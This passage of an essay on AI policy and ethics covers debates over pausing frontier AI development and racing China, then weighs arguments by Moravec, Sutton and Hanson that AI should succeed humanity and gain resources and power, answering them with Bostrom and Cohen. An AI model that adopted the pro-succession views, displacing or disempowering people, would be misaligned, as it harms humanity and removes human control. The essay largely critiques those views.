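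David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large companies could afford to comply with rules that small ones could not. The danger is that limits on competition will end up protecting monopolies. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this by exempting smaller companies, but the exemption has a weakness because people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards.

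The sharpest disagreement concerns China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei as saying that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He would therefore pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing to China.

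By early December the companies had shown that they could quickly agree in public and accept delays of a few weeks, but no government had yet made them accept a long one. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it. A delay alone would not change which agents succeed afterwards, but governments could use the time to write taxes and rules on copying.

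### Welcoming successors

In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected robots to work for people at first and then, like grown children, leave to seek their own fortunes while humanity, their aged parent, faded away. He did not find this sad. In his later book *Robot* (1999), he advised humanity to give the machines every advantage and to bow out once it could no longer contribute.

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, thinks the succession from humans to AI is inevitable. He argues that humanity has no single authority that could prevent it, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, and that they won't stop at the human level. In his view, the most intelligent beings will then tend to gain resources and power. He suggests that people can choose to regard these beings as offspring and take pride in them.

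In the first step of his argument, Sutton denies that people can coordinate, which is what Lifland wants them to attempt. Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't make it good. Everyone dies eventually, but we still have reason to prevent early and painful deaths.

Hanson's defence relies less on inevitability. He regards AIs as descendants because they come from human culture and learn from what people have written. Our biological descendants would also become very unlike us if change continued long enough, just as we are unlike our distant ancestors. Someone who fears AI only because its values will differ from ours should therefore fear our remote biological descendants too. That is a fair challenge to anyone who wants human values never to change. But parents usually know that their children are conscious, while an AI might write movingly about grief without feeling any. Parents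 also have many years to influence their children.

These arguments support the claim that AIs could be worthy successors, which is different from the claim that the fitter deserve to win. Whether a successor is worthy depends on what it is like, including whether it is conscious, whether its life goes well and how it treats others. The second claim is based only on who won. Bostrom answers it by imagining a plague that kills all mammals. The plague would have proved fitter than its victims, but nobody would conclude that its victory was good.

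A defender of replacement might object that an advanced AI, unlike a germ, could perhaps think or love. That may be right, but then the AI would be worthy because it thinks or loves, not because it won. Fitness also depends on the rules. A high enough tax on outsourcing would make eudaemonic agents the fitter type, but it would not make them more deserving.

Even a worthy successor has no automatic right to push people aside. A young doctor isn't entitled to the house of the old doctor she replaces, even if she is much better at the job. Replacing humanity by killing or impoverishing people would harm them, however wonderful the lives that followed. Some utilitarians would accept that harm if the AIs gained enough happiness from the resources. But people and AIs might be able to share those resources, and a small share could support a great many people. In the tax example, humans could keep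 a tenth of all wealth while growth fell only from 10 to 9.3 per cent.

### Worth without usefulness

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. For example, a woman who loves her husband wouldn't exchange him for a kinder and funnier man. On this view, humanity could be worth preserving even if it isn't the best at any task.

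Cohen did not think this reason outweighs every other, and it applies only to what is valuable, so it gives no reason to preserve jealousy or back pain. The argument supports keeping humanity in existence, but not giving humans every galaxy. It could also protect AIs once they exist, if their lives have value too.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers what people would do all day if technology had solved every practical problem. They would lose paid work, and machines might also make much of the effort in private life unnecessary. If a pill kept people as fit as exercise does, they would have one less reason to go running, and if a robot were better at calming babies, parents might wonder whether they should do it themselves.

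He thinks much could remain. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also invent purposes, as they do in games. Someone who decides to climb a mountain on foot has a goal that a helicopter can't achieve for her. Other purposes come from the people around us. A girl who wants her father to watch her school play won't be satisfied if he sends a robot, even an attentive one.

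There is some evidence that such lives can go well. Many retired people enjoy themselves, and nobody thinks a small child's life is worthless because she produces nothing. People who lose their jobs often become unhappy, but they usually lose income and status as well, so their experience is a poor guide to a world in which everyone has enough and nobody has a job. But *Deep Utopia* largely assumes that people have already solved the problem of competition. The woman on the mountain still depends on agents to grow her food, and on rules that give them a reason to share it with her.
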